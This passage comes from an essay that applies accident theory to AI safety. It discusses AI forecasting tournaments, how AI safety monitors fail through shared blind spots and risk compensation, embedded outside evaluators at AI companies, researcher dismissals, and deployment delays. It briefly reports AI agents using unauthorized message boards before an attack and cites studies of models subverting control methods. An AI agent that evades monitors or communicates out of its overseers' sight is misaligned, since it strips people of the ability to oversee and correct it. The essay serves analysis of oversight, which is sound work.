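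However, a proof only shows that a program meets its specification. The Mars Polar Lander's software met its specification but still shut down the engines too early. A proof also doesn't protect against the false beliefs behind epistemic accidents. If engineers wrongly tell the AI that the glue in a fuselage always bonds properly, it may produce a logically valid proof that the aircraft is safe when it isn't.

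### Reading every report

AI could also compare every safety report with every other, which the US nuclear regulator could not do with the roughly 2,000 it received each year around 1980. A thousand copies of a model, spending ten seconds on each of the two million pairs, would finish in under six hours.

AI could help when somebody knows an important fact but the people who need it do not. Before Three Mile Island, the regulator had Michelson's analysis of how operators might be misled, and one of its officials had warned of the same mistake. An AI that read both would probably have connected them. It could also have told the operators about the warning during the accident.

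It is less clear that an AI reader would have helped Babcock & Wilcox, where Dunn's memo had already described the danger and proposed a new instruction for operators. The memo stalled because other work had priority and some engineers feared the instruction was itself dangerous. An AI could have sent reminders, but someone would still have had to decide whether the instruction was safe.

The collision near Reagan National Airport in January 2025 shows how little the ability to analyze data may matter. Ordinary software could have found the earlier close calls in the FAA's data, but investigators counted them only after the crash. Dietterich recommended continuous monitoring for near misses. An AI system that did this without waiting for a request would have removed one obstacle, but it would have helped only if somebody had been required to respond to its warnings.

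An AI reader might also be less likely than people to mistake a lucky escape for good management. But AI models learn from human writing, which often gives managers credit for good luck, so they may have picked up the same bias. They can also miss things, as METR found when it used a model to search the records of the July 2026 attack for signs of tampering.

### Questions nobody asked

Forecasting would seem to be the most direct cure for ignorance, and AI has improved at it quickly. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems put probabilities on the same future events. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores since 2024:

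| Season | Professionals' lead, in points per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

Chance could easily explain the summer gap (p = 0.935), so the two teams were practically level. Four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a different test, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably matched its best human forecasters.

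These results provide little evidence about predicting normal accidents, because in a tournament someone has already thought of the event. A typical question, according to Metaculus, is how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. A comparable question in 1978 would have been whether the operators of some reactor would cut the flow of cooling water during a leak. To write that question, someone would already have had to identify the possible accident, which is most of the difficulty in predicting it.

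Some habits that help in tournaments might even hurt when the goal is to prevent accidents. Metaculus tells its own AI forecasters that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome". That is sound advice for most questions, but the managers of a drifting organization already tend to expect tomorrow to be like today. None of the forecasters with this instruction made the top ten in spring 2026, so the best systems may work differently. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, thinks AI's great advantage is that it can ground almost every part of a forecast in historical frequencies and detailed analysis, but a true system accident has no historical frequency. He also says that AI systems sometimes miss connections that other forecasters would make, and unexpected connections cause system accidents.

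Tournaments also cannot test judgments about very rare events. If one forecaster gave each of 99 possible disasters a 1 in 1,000 chance, another gave each a 1 in 10,000 chance, and none happened, their scores would be almost the same. Yet the difference between those two probabilities could determine whether a nuclear plant should run.

Still, AI can write questions as well as answer them. De Neufville argues that decision-makers need to explore many alternatives and learn what would make each outcome more likely, which is too slow and expensive with human forecasters. An engineer could have an AI system generate thousands of ways a plant might fail and estimate the probability of each. To test this, researchers could give the system the design documents of plants that later had accidents, then count how many of the dangerous interactions it identified and how many false ones it listed. The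 accidents would have to be absent from the model's training data, so Three Mile Island would not work as a test.

### The monitor as another part

Dietterich wanted AI to monitor the people as well as the machines. It would look for overconfidence, complacency, reduced attention and similar faults in a team, and could halt operations when it found them. A sailor on an aircraft carrier can also stop flight operations, but does not monitor the captain for overconfidence.

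Perrow's objection to safety devices also applies to AI monitors. A monitor is one more part that can fail, and one with the power to stop a plant can interact with everything in it. NORAD's line test was also a safeguard, and it produced the false warnings of June 1980. Stopping is not always safe, because an airliner cannot halt in flight and a reactor needs cooling after it shuts down. If 1,000 plants used the same monitor, one misreading could stop them all on the same day.

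A monitor may also share the blind spots of the system it watches. Suppose an AI system attempts 1,000 dangerous actions a year and its monitor misses one in 100 of those it can recognize. If the monitor can recognize them all, ten get through. If it shares the system's blind spot for 5 per cent of them, it misses all 50 of those and about ten of the rest, so about 60 get through. Cutting its miss rate on the rest to one in 1,000 would only reduce the total to about 51.

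Dietterich proposed combining diverse models so that no single model's errors would be critical. The forecasting tournaments offer some evidence on this. In spring 2026, the best AI forecaster alone trailed the professionals by about 4.5 points, while teams of two to ten trailed by about two. Larger teams did worse, and in the summer a team of all 274 trailed by 12. A few good models therefore seem better than one, though the differences among small teams were within the noise. The tournaments combined forecasts by taking a median or an average, so if only one model noticed a danger, its warning would have little effect on the result. A safety monitor might work better if any one model could raise the alarm, though this would cause more false alarms.

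Good monitoring can also lead people to take more risk. If a monitor stops nine in ten dangerous actions and the company responds by giving its agents 20 times as much work, twice as many dangerous actions will get through as before. Each task would be safer, and the company might reasonably think the extra work was worth it. But for irreversible harm, the total number of dangerous actions that get through matters more than the rate per task.

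Dietterich also concluded that nobody should deploy AI in high-risk settings where the surrounding organization cannot be highly reliable. He cited a report that the US Navy adopted the practices of high reliability organizations on its Aegis cruisers after one of them, the *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner. The same standard could apply to companies that build AI.

### Outsiders inside AI companies

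In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a position close to high reliability theory. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on the choices of developers and governments, and that the right choices can make it "very small". Perrow would have asked how an organization under pressure to compete could keep making the right choices.

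One way to find out is to let outsiders watch. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, makes what is in effect a structural argument for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). The paper argues that the way a company runs a model, including whether its monitors cover every use and how it reacts to worrying behaviour, can matter as much to safety as the model does. Apollo points out that testing a finished model could not have caught the July attack, which arose much earlier in development.

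In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic compares them to the bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings, but it can require redactions within agreed categories, and it decides what falls within them.

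The arrangement addresses several of Sagan's obstacles to learning. Outsiders have less reason than employees to write flattering reports, and they can talk to people in different parts of the company. Secrecy is harder to overcome. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not only information in the agreed categories, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected the evidence for them.

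A British House of Commons committee then asked about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to give it the full report because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this makes it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The concern about other developers deserves some weight, because publishing a way to speed up AI research could add to the pressure that makes accidents more likely. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and outsiders cannot tell how much was redacted for each purpose.

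Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Perrow had a similar worry about the Berkeley researchers, who needed the Navy's permission to go to sea. Close ties are a reason to want more than one evaluator, and Anthropic has also engaged the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic admits in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

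OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The work is narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that has four months to find out whether models try to subvert the methods used to control them.

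Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but noted that the agreements fell short of a September pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators access like an employee's. EconoTimes reported in *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) that by early December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to reach a finding. The public knows this because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work. An evaluator without that right might have published a reassuring report, and readers would not have known what it had been unable to check.

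### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend on employees who will talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reports both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was the job.

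Outsiders lack the evidence to decide between these accounts, and both could be partly right. A company that lets evaluators in still needs rules about confidential material, and a researcher might break one for a good reason. The effect on learning depends less on who was right than on what the remaining employees believe. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

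Aviation regulators eased a similar fear by having pilots send their reports to NASA, which could not punish them, and by stating in advance what immunity covered. If AI companies had a comparable rule for what employees may tell an outside evaluator, a case like Korbak's would be easier to judge.

### Fourteen days of slack

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In Perrow's terms, this is a call for looser coupling between one generation of AI and the next. On 30 November, Amodei announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. The company had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment.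 *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that if Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait for every new model, AI that could fully automate AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that could do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The six-week delay in training would have an effect of only two or three days, because other research would continue in the meantime. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about the wait, calculating that over six generations of models it would delay a possible catastrophe by 84 days.

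Slack is valuable both for the delay itself and because it gives people a chance to notice that something is wrong. Suppose a dangerous fault in a new model takes 30 days to find on average, with the same chance of discovery each day. A wait of 14 days would catch about 37 per cent of such faults, 60 days about 86 per cent, and 90 days about 95 per cent. Amodei proposes that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which on these invented figures would catch more than twice as many faults as 14 days.

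Extra time helps only if people use it. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May, about two months before the attack on Hugging Face, and the company did not stop them in time. Anthropic's wait also covers only capabilities research, so it would not obviously delay a test like the one in which the July attack began.

The wait is also voluntary, and a company that waits while its rivals do not may fall behind. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This production pressure is a good reason to expect a company's voluntary slack to shrink when the race gets closer. A legal minimum for every company would remove much of the penalty for waiting, but only in countries that adopted it.
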